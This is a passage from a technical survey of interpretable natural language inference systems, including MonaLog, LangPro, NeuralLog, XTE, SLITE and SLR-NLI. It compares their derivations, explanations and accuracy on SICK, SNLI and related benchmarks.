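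Missing dictionary entries aren't the only cause. "Not every person is walking" means the same as "Some person is not walking", but the calculus can't show it:

1. Deleting "not" gives negation.
2. Replacing "every" with "some" gives forward entailment, and the join so far is cover.
3. Inserting "not" before "walking" gives negation, which "some" turns into cover. Cover joined with cover leaves five relations possible.

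No other order of these three edits settles the question. Longer chains are also more likely to fail. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations picked at random, all information was lost after only five joins on average.

A neutral verdict is therefore much less informative than a verdict of entailment or contradiction. A user can check each step of the derivation behind those two, but "neutral" may mean only that the program failed to find a derivation.

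NatLog's results show where the calculus is useful. It was 70% accurate on the single-premise problems in FraCaS, a test suite written to cover particular kinds of inference, and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers such as "every" and "no". It was only 59% accurate on the third RTE challenge, which required a yes or no answer and had longer premises with many paraphrases. Even this early system used machine learning to predict the relations between words, and it took the edits from other sources instead of working them out itself.

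### Three programs that search for a derivation

In *MonaLog*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked how well the simplest possible logical system could do. MonaLog generates sentences from the premise until one matches the hypothesis. It first parses the premise and marks each word with an arrow showing whether a more general or a more specific expression can replace it. In "All schoolgirls are on the train", the arrow on "schoolgirls" points down, meaning a more specific expression can replace it, so the program can generate "All happy schoolgirls are on the train". It generates contradictions with rules such as negating the main verb or swapping "some" and "no". By default, it makes at most two replacements in a row and returns neutral if the hypothesis hasn't appeared by then.

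MonaLog takes its word relations from WordNet, but only for words in the two sentences. A short handwritten list adds relations that WordNet lacks, such as "every" entailing "most" and "most" entailing "some". The user sees a chain of ordinary sentences, for example from "A schoolgirl with a black bag is on a crowded train" to "A girl with a black bag is on a crowded train".

LangPro searches for a counterexample instead of a path. Abzianidze (2017), in *LangPro*, describes how the program parses both texts into logical forms that keep most of their words, then tries to construct a situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis false. For the walking woman, the search would go roughly like this:

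1. Suppose "A blonde woman is walking" is true and "A person is walking" is false.
2. The first sentence requires someone, c, who is a blonde woman and is walking.
3. If the second sentence is false, c either isn't a person or isn't walking.
4. The first option conflicts with the fact that every woman is a person, and the second conflicts with step 2.

Both options fail, so no counterexample exists and the premise entails the hypothesis. A second search tests for contradiction by assuming that both sentences are true. LangPro has about 80 inference rules, most of them collected by hand, and takes its word relations from WordNet. It can show the user the whole proof as a tree. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) points out that these proofs are faithful to the underlying method. The proofs are harder to read than MonaLog's because each entry in the tree is a term in formal notation.

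NeuralLog returns to editing but adds neural networks. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, treat inference as finding a route from the premise to the hypothesis. At each step, the program generates possible next sentences and continues from those closest to the hypothesis, as measured by a network that turns sentences into vectors. It has three kinds of edit:

- It replaces words, using WordNet, a second database called ConceptNet, and some handwritten relations.
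- It deletes or inserts modifiers where the context allows.
- It replaces a phrase with a paraphrase if a network called ALBERT gives the pair a probability above 0.85.

In one example, the premise describes a motorcyclist with a red helmet riding a blue motorcycle down the road. The user sees the program delete "with a red helmet", delete "blue" and change "down the road" to "along a roadway". The first two steps follow from rules, and the third depends on the network's prediction.

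### Results on SICK

| System | How it reaches the label | Accuracy on SICK |
|---|---|---|
| MonaLog | Rules and WordNet | 77.2% |
| LangPro, 2015 version | Rules, WordNet and about 30 handwritten word relations | 81.4% |
| LangPro, 2020 version | Rules, WordNet and word relations learned from SICK | 84.4% |
| BERT | Neural network | 85.5% |
| NeuralLog | Rules, word databases and a paraphrase network | 90.3% |

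The figure for BERT is an average over five training runs by Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*. Hu and colleagues' own BERT model scored 86.7%. Always answering "neutral" would score 56.4%.

Accuracy alone makes the symbolic systems look less reliable than they are, because they often fail to find a proof but are usually right when they find one. When MonaLog answered "entailment" it was right 97.8% of the time, but it found only 47% of the entailments. The 2015 version of LangPro was right in 98% of its entailment and contradiction verdicts and found 58% of the real cases.

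Abzianidze (2020), in *Learning as Abduction*, tried to help LangPro find more proofs by working backwards from labelled training pairs. When LangPro fails to prove a pair that people labelled as an entailment or contradiction, it looks for a missing word relation that would complete the proof. It keeps the relation only if doing so raises accuracy on the training data. With three parsers combined, the method raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.4%, but the share of proofs that were correct fell from 97.6% to 94.3%.

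Abzianidze could read all 312 learned relations, and judged 27% correct, 29% wrong, 29% correct but reversed, and 16% true only in certain contexts. One of the wrong ones was that every dog is a bulldog. LangPro learned it from two sentences that SICK labels as a contradiction, one saying that a monkey brushes a dog and the other that the monkey doesn't brush a bulldog. A neural network could learn an equally bad rule from the same pair, but it has no list of rules where someone could find and delete it.

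NeuralLog's accuracy depends on both its logical and neural parts. It fell to 71.4% without the paraphrase network, and to 74.7% without the rules for replacing words and editing modifiers. The 71.4% is lower than MonaLog's score, perhaps because MonaLog has handwritten rules for common rewordings, such as turning a passive sentence into an active one.

The rules are most useful where the direction of an inference matters. On MED, a dataset of such inferences, NeuralLog scored 93.4% and a BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 44.7%. BERT got only 22.8% of downward inferences, such as those after "no", right. Extra training on similar examples raised its overall score to 71.6%. On SICK, NeuralLog beats BERT but not newer networks such as RoBERTa, which scored 90.6% in *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025).

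Some of MonaLog's apparent errors come from inconsistent labels in SICK. Hu and colleagues traced 19 of them to pairs that swap "man" and "woman", such as "A man is cutting a fish" and "A woman is slicing a fish". SICK labels those pairs neutral, but it labels at least 17 similar pairs as contradictions. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether both sentences describe the same person. After Hu and colleagues corrected part of the dataset, MonaLog's accuracy rose to 81.7%.

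### Why SICK suits logic and SNLI does not

Editing rules produced many of SICK's sentences, so the two texts in an entailment or contradiction often differ by only one or two small changes, as Stacey and colleagues point out. This is why MonaLog can solve so many pairs with at most two replacements. MonaLog's developers also studied its failures on SICK's trial data before the final test, and LangPro's rules came partly from the same data, so both systems' scores partly reflect fitting the rules to this dataset.

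SNLI's freely written hypotheses often depend on knowledge that neither the premise nor the hypothesis states, such as the fact that someone holding a stick isn't empty-handed. No simple word replacement supplies that fact, and a chain of insertions and deletions would quickly become uninformative.

Larger dictionaries might not be enough. Torres-Moreno and colleagues report that MonaLog falls even further behind on subsets of SICK chosen to test logic and common sense, although natural logic should be good at logical inference. They take this as evidence that MonaLog covers too few kinds of inference, though they are presenting a competing system.

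### Letting a network choose the relations

To apply natural logic to SNLI, a network can predict the relations instead of looking them up. In *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built neural modules that imitate the operations of natural logic and trained them together. Stacey and colleagues say the model predicts one of the seven relations for each word, and give its SNLI accuracy as 81.2%.

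A 2022 system by Feng, Yang, Zhu and Greenspan predicts a relation for each phrase of the hypothesis rather than each word, and reached 87.8%. Its language model, GPT-2, receives the premise, the phrase and all earlier phrases of the hypothesis. SNLI has no labels for individual phrases, so the system learns its choices from rewards, through reinforcement learning. The BERT classifier that Stacey and colleagues used for comparison scored 90.8%, so predicting phrases closed about two thirds of the gap.

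A reader can see which relations the network chose but not why it chose them. Given "A blonde woman is walking" and "A woman is sleeping", a network might output alternation for "is sleeping" because the two activities exclude each other, or only because hypotheses containing "sleeping" are often contradictions. The proof would look the same either way. A developer could test this by changing the premise to "A woman is lying in bed with her eyes closed" and checking whether the relation changes.

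Shi, Ding and colleagues (2021) apply a similar method to science questions in *Neural Natural Logic Inference for Interpretable Question Answering*. Their system builds a path of natural logic steps between a proposed answer and a supporting fact, and a network then scores how well the fact entails the sentences along the path. The system had the best results on two public datasets, so natural logic steps don't always reduce accuracy.

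ProoFVer, by Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, applies the approach to fact-checking. A network generates the proof as a sequence of phrases from the claim, each matched with a phrase from the evidence and labelled with a natural logic relation. A fixed procedure then derives the verdict from the relations. A fact-checker can see which evidence the system matched to each part of the claim, but the network produces both the matches and the relations, so a wrong match can produce a proof that looks valid but uses the wrong evidence.

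### Letting a network choose the edits

The *MorphNLI* system also edits one sentence into the other, but without the seven relations. A language model, GPT-4o mini, turns the premise into the hypothesis through replacements first, then deletions, then insertions. An ordinary entailment classifier such as RoBERTa labels each step as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If every step is labelled entailment, so is the whole pair. Otherwise, the pair gets the first label that isn't entailment.

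To train the editing model, Negru and colleagues wrote the steps for 40 pairs by hand and used them as examples for a larger model, which generated steps for about 10,000 SNLI pairs. They kept 3,027 pairs after removing those with faulty steps or steps that led to the wrong label. The table shows how editing changed RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with edits |
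|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | SICK | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.6% | 57.7% |
| SICK | MultiNLI | 53.0% | 58.3% |

Editing lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it on unfamiliar data, where it is still low. Smaller steps may make it harder for the classifier to use shortcuts learned from one dataset. Editing didn't consistently help a stronger classifier, GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 60.4% to 61.1% on SICK but fell from 83.6% to 73.6% on MultiNLI.

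Negru and colleagues describe the explanations as guaranteed to be faithful. This is true of the final rule, since the labels of the steps determine the verdict, but neural networks produce both the edits and the labels. In a sample of 20 errors from each dataset, the classifier caused about half, for instance by not recognising that grazing in a field implies grass. In a sample of about 5,500 pairs, the editing model produced no intermediate sentences for 28%, so there were no steps to inspect and the classifier judged the original pair as usual.

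Using only three labels also loses information that the seven relations preserve. To get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", the editing model might first replace "cat" with "poodle" and then insert "not". The first step is a contradiction, so the rule returns contradiction whatever comes next. In natural logic, the first step gives alternation and the second gives negation, which combine into forward entailment, the correct answer. But the simpler rule did better than the natural logic procedure in early experiments, perhaps because the edits were too loose for a strict calculus.

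The four people who rated the explanations gave the edits 71% of the available points on SICK and GPT-4o's written reasoning 63%. On MultiNLI, the edits got 70% and GPT-4o's reasoning got 93%. The texts in a MultiNLI pair are longer and share fewer words, so the editing model tends to replace large stretches at once, which makes each step almost as hard to judge as the original pair.

### Does the explanation disappear where it is needed most?

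Hybrid systems use logic to label some sentence pairs and a neural network to label the rest. Hu and colleagues used MonaLog's answer when it found an entailment or contradiction, and BERT's when MonaLog returned neutral. The hybrid scored 85.4% on the original SICK labels, slightly worse than BERT alone, and 86.0% on the partly corrected labels, where BERT alone scored 85.0%.

Stacey and colleagues object that such hybrid systems gain accuracy but lose interpretability. Judging by its precision and recall, MonaLog returns neutral for about 73% of the original test pairs, and the hybrid takes its verdicts on those pairs from BERT, which gives no derivation. They include every pair the hybrid labels neutral and every pair that needs knowledge or rewording beyond MonaLog's rules. Most of the pairs with proofs are ones a reader could judge without help.

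The objection applies less well to Hy-NLI, by Kalouli, Crouch and de Paiva (2020), which scored 86.5% on SICK. Chen and colleagues explain that Hy-NLI sends linguistically difficult pairs to its symbolic part and simpler ones to a network. The symbolic part provides a derivation for the kinds of sentence that networks have often got wrong, such as those with negation. But networks can also fail on simple sentences, and Hy-NLI has to learn which pairs to send where. If it wrongly sends a pair to the network, the user gets no derivation and may not know why.

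NeuralLog avoids this division by using its network inside the derivation. A user doesn't need to know why ALBERT accepted "along a roadway" as a paraphrase of "down the road", because anyone who speaks English can check that step. This is an advantage over a network that judges the whole pair, as long as the steps are small and the search succeeds. The search finds no path from the premise "One man is doing a bicycle trick in midair" to the hypothesis "The cyclist is performing a trick in the air", because NeuralLog lacks the fact that a man doing a bicycle trick is a cyclist. The user then has no step to check and no indication of which fact was missing.

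## Can dictionary definitions and lexical features justify an entailment?

NeuralLog couldn't connect a man doing a bicycle trick with a cyclist because it had no fact linking the two. An ordinary dictionary might have helped, since it would define a cyclist as someone who rides a bicycle. Some systems search dictionary definitions for a chain of facts that leads from the premise to the hypothesis. Others look up how the words in the two texts are related and feed the results into a simple formula.

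### Word relations that anyone can look up

WordNet groups English words that share a meaning and links each group to more general, more specific and opposite ones. Each group also has a short definition. ConceptNet is a graph with a wider range of links, including part-whole relations and common-sense associations. It also supplies a vector for each term, so a program can measure how similar two words are even if no link joins them.

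In *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva tested how well WordNet alone could judge entailment in SICK. They took the 2,936 pairs in which each sentence has at most one word that the other lacks, such as a pair that swaps "kids" for "children". Their program looked up the relation between the two words, and used handwritten rules for words that WordNet doesn't cover, such as "not". It labelled 1,651 pairs, and a manual check found only 33 errors, all in pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "A baby is licking a dog" and "A dog is licking a baby".

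The program couldn't label the other 1,285 pairs. WordNet lacked only about 15 of SICK's 1,100 nouns, so missing words explain few of these failures. In most cases WordNet had both words but no suitable link between them.

The definitions contain many facts that the links leave out. *Recognizing and Justifying Text Entailment through Distributional Navigation on Definition Graphs* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh) turns the definitions into a graph that a program can search. The graph splits each definition into parts, such as the kind of thing a word names, its distinguishing qualities and its purpose. In one example, the premise is that many cellphones have digital cameras, and the hypothesis is that they can take pictures. The program finds that a digital camera is a kind of camera, that a camera is defined as equipment for taking photographs, and that "photograph" is a synonym of "picture".

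### How XTE chooses a method

XTE, the 2020 system by Silva and colleagues, combines this search with a comparison of grammar. It answers only yes or no, and chooses a method by counting shared words:

1. It removes very common words, such as "a" and "is", from both texts.
2. If the texts share some of their remaining words, it searches the dictionary. It assumes that a shared word names something both texts describe, and that the other words may be related descriptions of it.
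3. If one text contains all the words of the other, or they share none, it compares their grammar.
4. A separate check looks for negation, opposites, an extra clause in the hypothesis, or a hypothesis word that is more specific than one in the premise. Any of these turns a yes into a no.

To compare grammar, XTE draws each sentence as a tree that shows which words depend on which. It then finds the cheapest way to turn the premise's tree into the hypothesis's tree by inserting, deleting and replacing nodes. Replacements cost the most. The score is

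relDist = dist / diff

where dist is the total cost and diff is the difference in size between the trees. XTE answers yes if the score is below a threshold learned from training data.

This formula gives good scores to hypotheses made by deleting parts of the premise, which is one of the shortcuts that led to BERT's errors on HANS. Suppose each insertion or deletion counts as 1. In a typical parse, turning "The doctor near the actor danced" into "The actor danced" takes six deletions, and the trees differ by six nodes. The score is therefore 1, the best possible for trees of different sizes, although the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

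A valid rewording can score worse. Silva and colleagues give "The badger is burrowing a hole" and "A hole is being burrowed by the badger" as an example of a grammatical variation. The second sentence has more nodes, and its subject and object have different grammatical labels, so the score must be above 1. Any threshold that accepts the badger pair will also accept the actor pair. For the baby and dog pair, the trees are the same size, so diff is zero and the formula is undefined.

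XTE can also choose the wrong method. It correctly found that "A man is exercising" entails "A man is doing physical activity", because Wiktionary defines exercising as performing physical activity. If the hypothesis began with "A person" instead, it would still follow, but the texts would no longer share any of the words that XTE counts, so XTE would compare their grammar instead of using the dictionary. Even if it still answered yes, the user wouldn't see the definition that justifies the answer.

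Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *Exploring Knowledge Graphs in an Interpretable Composite Approach for Text Entailment*, defend the rule by arguing that texts with no words in common are probably about different things, though they acknowledge that this isn't certain.

### From "signatory" to "agreement"

One of XTE's examples has the premise "Iran is a signatory to the Chemical Weapons Convention" and the hypothesis "The Chemical Weapons Convention is an agreement". The texts share the name of the convention, so XTE searches the dictionary:

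1. It sets the shared words aside, which leaves "Iran" and "signatory" in the premise and "agreement" in the hypothesis.
2. It compares word vectors and picks "signatory" and "agreement" as the most closely related pair.
3. It looks up "signatory" and keeps the parts of the definition whose vectors are closest to "agreement".
4. It looks up the main words of those parts, and continues until it reaches "agreement", a synonym of it, or a limit on the length of the path.
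5. It takes the shortest path it has found and writes it out in sentences.

The resulting justification has three steps. A signatory signs a document and is bound by it, a document is an account of ownership or obligation, and an obligation is a kind of agreement.

XTE would have answered no if it had found no path, so the path is a faithful explanation of its answer. Silva and colleagues make clear that it isn't a proof. A document that records an obligation is not itself an obligation, and the signatory in the premise is Iran, not the convention. Natural logic has a table for working out the overall relation from a chain of relations, but XTE treats any chain as an entailment.

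XTE's weakness is that it requires a shared word but never checks that the two words it links describe that shared word. If the hypothesis becomes "Iran is an agreement", the texts still share the word "Iran", and XTE can still link "signatory" to "agreement". None of its four checks seems to apply, so it would probably answer yes again, perhaps with the shorter justification that a convention is an agreement.

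A system by Kovács and colleagues judges entailment between single words. It also builds graphs from dictionary definitions, but it labels the links and follows only certain kinds. If a dictionary defines a nose as a protuberance on the face, for example, the program has to block the path through "on", because a nose is a protuberance but not a face. An early version found only about a third of the true entailments in one dataset, but the entailments it predicted were almost always correct.

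### Does the dictionary improve the verdicts?

Silva and colleagues tested XTE on four datasets. RTE3 comes from the third RTE challenge. For SICK, they merged the contradiction and neutral labels into "no". BPI has 250 pairs chosen to require world knowledge. GHS has 800 pairs from *The Guardian*, and its positive examples pair the first sentence of a news story with its headline. The table gives F1 scores for the "yes" answers, including scores for four versions of XTE that use different dictionaries.

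| System | RTE3 | SICK | BPI | GHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar comparison alone | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Classifier using grammar and word relations | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Dictionary search alone (2018) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| XTE with WordNet | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| XTE with Webster's (1913) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| XTE with Wiktionary | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
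| XTE with Wikipedia | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With WordNet, XTE beats all three baselines on every dataset, which supports combining the two methods. But F1 can be high for a system that labels too many pairs positive. RTE3, BPI and GHS contain equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, so labeling every pair positive would give an F1 of about 0.67 on each, higher than any score in the table. In the 2019 experiments, one baseline labeled all but two of the GHS pairs positive and scored 0.66, while the best version of Silva and colleagues' system scored 0.60.

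The WordNet version looks weaker when judged by accuracy. Its published precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 58% on both RTE3 and BPI, 65% on GHS and 71% on SICK, where always answering no would also score 71%.

The Wikipedia graph was the largest dictionary but the least useful. It has 859,087 definitions, compared with 93,699 in the WordNet graph, but it doesn't define verbs and lacks many basic nouns, such as "violence". Webster's is too old to include "website", or "recall" in the sense of calling back faulty products. That sense matters for one BPI pair, in which a recall of laptop batteries entails that the batteries were defective. WordNet's definition of "recall" mentions a defective product, so the search succeeds with WordNet.

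Wiktionary has nearly five times as many definitions as WordNet, but some of them omit facts needed for an inference. In one example, the premise is that soldiers died in an ambush, and the hypothesis is that they were "attacked by surprise". WordNet's definition of "ambush" includes surprise. The Wiktionary justification shows only that an ambush is a kind of attack, which leaves "by surprise" unsupported.

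### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Evaluators checked the justifications that XTE produced with WordNet for positive pairs. They accepted a justification if it linked the right words and gave the right relation between them. They accepted 77.1% on SICK, 61.3% on BPI, 50.3% on RTE3 and 43.3% on GHS. RTE3 and GHS have long premises, which contain more words that XTE can link to the hypothesis by mistake.

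In one RTE3 pair, the premise is that Lindsey Beverly, a new executive assistant, is joining Pinkerton at the Chamber of Commerce, and the hypothesis is that Pinkerton works with Beverly. XTE correctly classified this as an entailment, but its justification used a path that could link an assistant to anyone's work: an assistant contributes to an effort, and "effort" is a synonym of "work".

This explanation is faithful but unconvincing, unlike many that language models write. A fact-checker who reads it can see that the answer was right only by luck and judge the pair again. XTE is therefore useful where someone reads every justification, but not where a program acts on its answers without anyone checking them, because 30% to 50% of the WordNet version's "yes" answers are wrong.

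When XTE answers no, the answer is harder to check than a yes, as with a neutral verdict in natural logic. XTE may only have lacked a definition or picked the wrong words to link.

### From word relations to a formula

A classifier can weigh word relations as evidence instead of requiring a path. Souza and Lopes (2025) did this in *A hybrid approach to Natural Language Inference for the SICK dataset*, with a system called IsoLex. As Torres-Moreno and colleagues describe it, IsoLex first filters pairs with an algorithm that looks for unusual BERT vectors, then takes word relations from WordNet and measures similarity with a second set of word vectors. It reduces sentences to a subject, verb and object, so it can lose information in phrases such as "the man who was running". The stages run in sequence, and later ones can't correct earlier mistakes.

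Torres-Moreno and colleagues designed their own system, SLITE (Semantic Layers for Interpretable Textual Entailment), to avoid this. It first lists the nouns and verbs of each text with their modifiers. For "A young player is throwing the red ball", the list includes "player" with "young" and "ball" with "red". SLITE then uses ConceptNet to sort the hypothesis's nouns and verbs into four groups:

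- Those that match or generalise one in the premise, which suggest entailment.
- Those that are more specific than one in the premise, which suggest neutral.
- Those that are opposites of one in the premise, which suggest contradiction.
- Those with no known relation to the premise.

From these groups and from word vectors, SLITE computes 17 numbers, called features. One of the most influential is

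E8 = (ρ_eq + 0.1ρ_sp) / (1 + ρ_nr H), or 0 if there is any opposite

Here ρ_eq is the share of the hypothesis's nouns and verbs in the matching or more general group, ρ_sp is the share in the more specific group, and ρ_nr is the share with no known relation. H, a number computed from word vectors, increases the penalty for unrelated words.

For "A blonde woman is walking" and "A person is walking", both "person" and "walking" belong to the first group, so E8 is 1. If the texts are swapped, "walking" still matches but "woman" is more specific than "person", so E8 falls to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. An opposite, such as "awake" for "asleep", would set E8 to 0.

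The last step is logistic regression, which computes a score for each label k:

scoreₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + wₖ₁₇x₁₇

The x values are the features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. LIME uses a similar formula to approximate another model around one input. In SLITE, the formula is the classifier, so each feature adds exactly its weight times its value to the score.

### What the 96% leaves out

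The table gives SLITE's accuracy on SICK and on SICK-CE, a version without the neutral pairs. The figures for IsoLex and RoBERTa come from Souza and Lopes.

| System | SICK, three labels | SICK-CE |
|---|---|---|
| SLITE | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| SLITE without the nine vector features | 79.6% | 95.5% |
| SLITE without the eight relation features | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| IsoLex | | 92% |
| RoBERTa | | 98% |

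Torres-Moreno and colleagues emphasise that SLITE comes within two points of RoBERTa, a network with 355 million weights, but SLITE still makes about twice as many errors. That comparison uses SICK-CE, which leaves out the neutral pairs that make up 57% of the full test set. On all three labels, SLITE is almost eight points below the 90.6% that Negru and colleagues report for RoBERTa.

SICK-CE is easy partly because many of SICK's contradictions contain an obvious negation. Kalouli and colleagues confirmed 1,100 contradictions, most of them through handwritten rules that include spotting "not" or "no". Used alone, one SLITE feature that drops almost to zero when it detects a negation or an opposite scores 94% on SICK-CE. SICK-CE also leaves out neutral pairs, which a user can't do in advance because finding them is part of the task.

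SLITE did better than BERT when the labelling changed. Torres-Moreno and colleagues trained both on a version of SICK relabelled according to stricter logic, then tested them on pairs whose original and new labels differ. SLITE got only 50.8% of these pairs right, but BERT got 29.4%. Torres-Moreno and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT had fitted the habits of one set of annotators more closely than SLITE had.

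SLITE's developers haven't yet tested it on HANS or ANLI. HANS would be a useful test because "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same nouns and verbs, so SLITE's feature E8 is 1 for this pair. Some of its other features ignore matching words that are too far apart in the two sentences, which might reveal the swap.

### How readable are the 17 features?

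The eight relation features mostly count things a person can check, such as how many words have a match. The other nine are harder to interpret because they measure similarities between word vectors. One of them, L10, removes the hypothesis words that ConceptNet lists as equal to, more general than or more specific than a word in the premise. It then sums each remaining word's similarity to its closest word in the premise and divides by the length of the hypothesis. A reader can follow this arithmetic but can't see why two vectors are similar.

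The calculations behind some features are themselves hard to interpret. E7 applies the formula for entropy, −Σ x log x, to a table of similarity scores. The formula measures uncertainty when the x values are probabilities that sum to one, but similarity scores need not sum to one. L12 uses transfer entropy, a measure devised for signals that change over time, to compare a table of similarities with the same table after its rows and columns are swapped. Knowing that the transfer entropy was high would not help a lawyer much in disputing a verdict.

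These features can largely determine a verdict. SLITE gave a probability of 0.999 that "A motorcyclist with a red helmet is riding a blue motorcycle down the road" entails "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway". The largest contributions were 1.152 from feature E7 and 0.976 from feature L10. NeuralLog's list of edits for a similar pair is much easier to check than these numbers.

Leaving out all nine vector features lowers the score by 3.2 points on SICK and 0.3 on SICK-CE. The simpler version still beats MonaLog's 77.2% on SICK, so a developer could reasonably accept the loss in return for explanations that make sense. It would still use some vectors, since E8 relies on them in its penalty for unrelated words.

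### Following an error back to its source

An early mistake in any of these systems can cause errors in later steps. WordNet lists "amalgamate" as a synonym of "mix", but Kalouli and colleagues couldn't use this for a pair about mixing eggs because a program that identifies word meanings had taken "amalgamating" for an adjective. If a verdict depends on four steps that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81% of the time. SLITE's features don't depend on one another, so the others can outweigh one that is wrong. But most of them rely on the same parser and the same ConceptNet links, so a mistake there can affect many features.

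A developer can often find a fault in SLITE by reading its rules. SLITE treats a word as negated only if the word immediately before it is a negation. In "No blonde woman is walking", "blonde" comes between "No" and "woman", so SLITE treats "woman" as a normal match for "woman" in "A woman is walking". The match counts towards entailment, but the correct label is neutral, because other women may be walking. McCoy and colleagues had to write thousands of test sentences to find comparable faults in BERT.

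Tracing an error to its source doesn't always make it easy to fix. SLITE gave a probability of 0.995 that a woman "putting away an instrument" entails that she is playing one, although SICK labels the pair a contradiction. Torres-Moreno and colleagues traced the error to ConceptNet, where "instrument" and "playing" are near-synonyms. A developer could easily delete that link, but SLITE would still have no feature representing the fact that nobody can play an instrument while putting it away.

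## Can a network judge parts of the hypothesis while a fixed rule decides the whole?

A neural network could learn from examples what SLITE has no feature for, such as the fact that nobody plays an instrument while putting it away. But an ordinary network gives one label for the whole hypothesis, and a user can't see which words were responsible. Some systems therefore ask the network for smaller judgements. They split the hypothesis into parts, often called atoms, and the network labels each part against the premise. A fixed aggregation rule then decides the whole:

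1. If the premise contradicts any part, the label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any part is neutral, the label is neutral.
3. Otherwise, the premise entails every part, and the label is entailment.

Stacey and colleagues built a system of this kind called SLR-NLI (Span Logical Reasoning). In their example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water" and the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". The system splits the hypothesis into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". The premise supports the first three spans but doesn't mention a surfboard, so the last span is neutral, which makes the whole pair neutral. The user gets the label and the three words that caused it.

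### Learning about spans from whole sentences

SLR-NLI ends a span after each noun phrase, and any words left over at the end form a last span. It also joins up to three neighbouring spans into longer ones, such as "a man in a wetsuit", because some words make sense only together. The surfboard hypothesis has nine spans in all. SLR-NLI gives BERT the premise with one span at a time and masks the rest of the hypothesis.

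Two small detectors then score each span from 0 to 1, one for neutrality and the other for contradiction. A score above 0.5 flags the span. If neither detector flags a span, the system treats it as entailed.

SNLI has labels only for whole pairs, so the data doesn't identify the surfboard as the neutral part. Stacey and colleagues train their model without labels for the parts by using the aggregation rule in reverse.

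| Label of the pair | Contradiction detector | Neutral detector |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Should flag nothing | Should flag nothing |
| Neutral | Should flag nothing | Should flag at least one span |
| Contradiction | Should flag at least one span | No training on this pair |

The last cell is blank in effect because a contradicted hypothesis may or may not contain neutral parts as well. To express "at least one", the training looks only at the highest score:

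span loss = (maxᵢ sᵢ − y)²

Here sᵢ is a detector's score for span i, and y is 1 if the detector should flag something and 0 if it shouldn't. Suppose the neutral detector gives its highest score in the surfboard pair, 0.60, to "carrying a surfboard". The pair is neutral, so y is 1, the loss is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, and training raises only that score. If people had labelled the pair an entailment, y would be 0, the loss would be 0.60² = 0.36, and training would lower the score.

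The detector might at first pick the wrong span, such as "a man". But "a man" also appears in many entailed pairs where the premise mentions a man, and those pairs lower its score. A surfboard that the premise doesn't mention should rarely appear in an entailed pair, so its score can stay high.

A second loss trains all the spans together. The network computes another number, Lᵢ, for each span, and averages these numbers using the detector's scores as weights:

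L = Σ aᵢLᵢ, where aᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sₖ

sentence loss = (σ(wL + b) − y)²

The function σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, and the network learns w and b during training. Stacey and colleagues found that this loss improves the span judgements. They discard L after training because it blends all the spans, so it can't show which one decided the label. Only the flags and the rule then determine the verdict.

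### What the spans cost and what they reveal

SLR-NLI scored 90.33% on SNLI, compared with 90.77% for an ordinary BERT classifier. On SICK, the scores were 85.43% and 85.52%. The best of the networks that predict natural logic relations lost much more accuracy, three points on SNLI.

Stacey and colleagues checked the spans using the words that people highlighted in e-SNLI. Where the highlighted words of a hypothesis formed one continuous stretch, they took every span containing all of those words and compared its label with the label of the pair. The labels matched for 84.75% of these spans. Without further guidance, the system tended to rely on the longer spans. Hiding these in a tenth of the training examples raised the figure to 87.91%, and training on the highlights themselves raised it to 88.29%. The check ignores spans that don't contain all the highlighted words, so a system could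 pass it and still flag "a man" for no good reason.

The flags can expose faults that a single label would hide. SLR-NLI sometimes labelled "a man" as entailed when the premise didn't give the person's gender, such as when it described a tattooed basketball player. A developer using an ordinary classifier would have seen only the final label and might never have suspected an assumption about gender.

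Judging spans also helped when training data was scarce. The table gives accuracy after training on only 1,000 pairs.

| Tested on | BERT, trained on SNLI | SLR-NLI, trained on SNLI | BERT, trained on SICK | SLR-NLI, trained on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 73.9% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 46.9% |
| SICK | 52.2% | 52.2% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 48.5% | 54.8% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
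| MultiNLI, other genres | 49.2% | 57.1% | 40.9% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.6% |

The version trained on SNLI also learned from the e-SNLI highlights, which BERT didn't have, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information. The version trained on SICK didn't use highlights and still gained about seven points on MultiNLI. Product-of-experts training, which is designed to discourage shortcuts, reached only 42.0% on the matched genres after training on 1,000 SNLI pairs.

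On HANS, SLR-NLI did no better than guessing. All the words of a HANS hypothesis occur in its premise, so splitting the hypothesis into smaller spans doesn't help. If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor", the short spans are "The doctor" and "paid the actor". Joining them gives the whole hypothesis, so BERT has to make the same comparison it got wrong before.

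### A softer version of the rule

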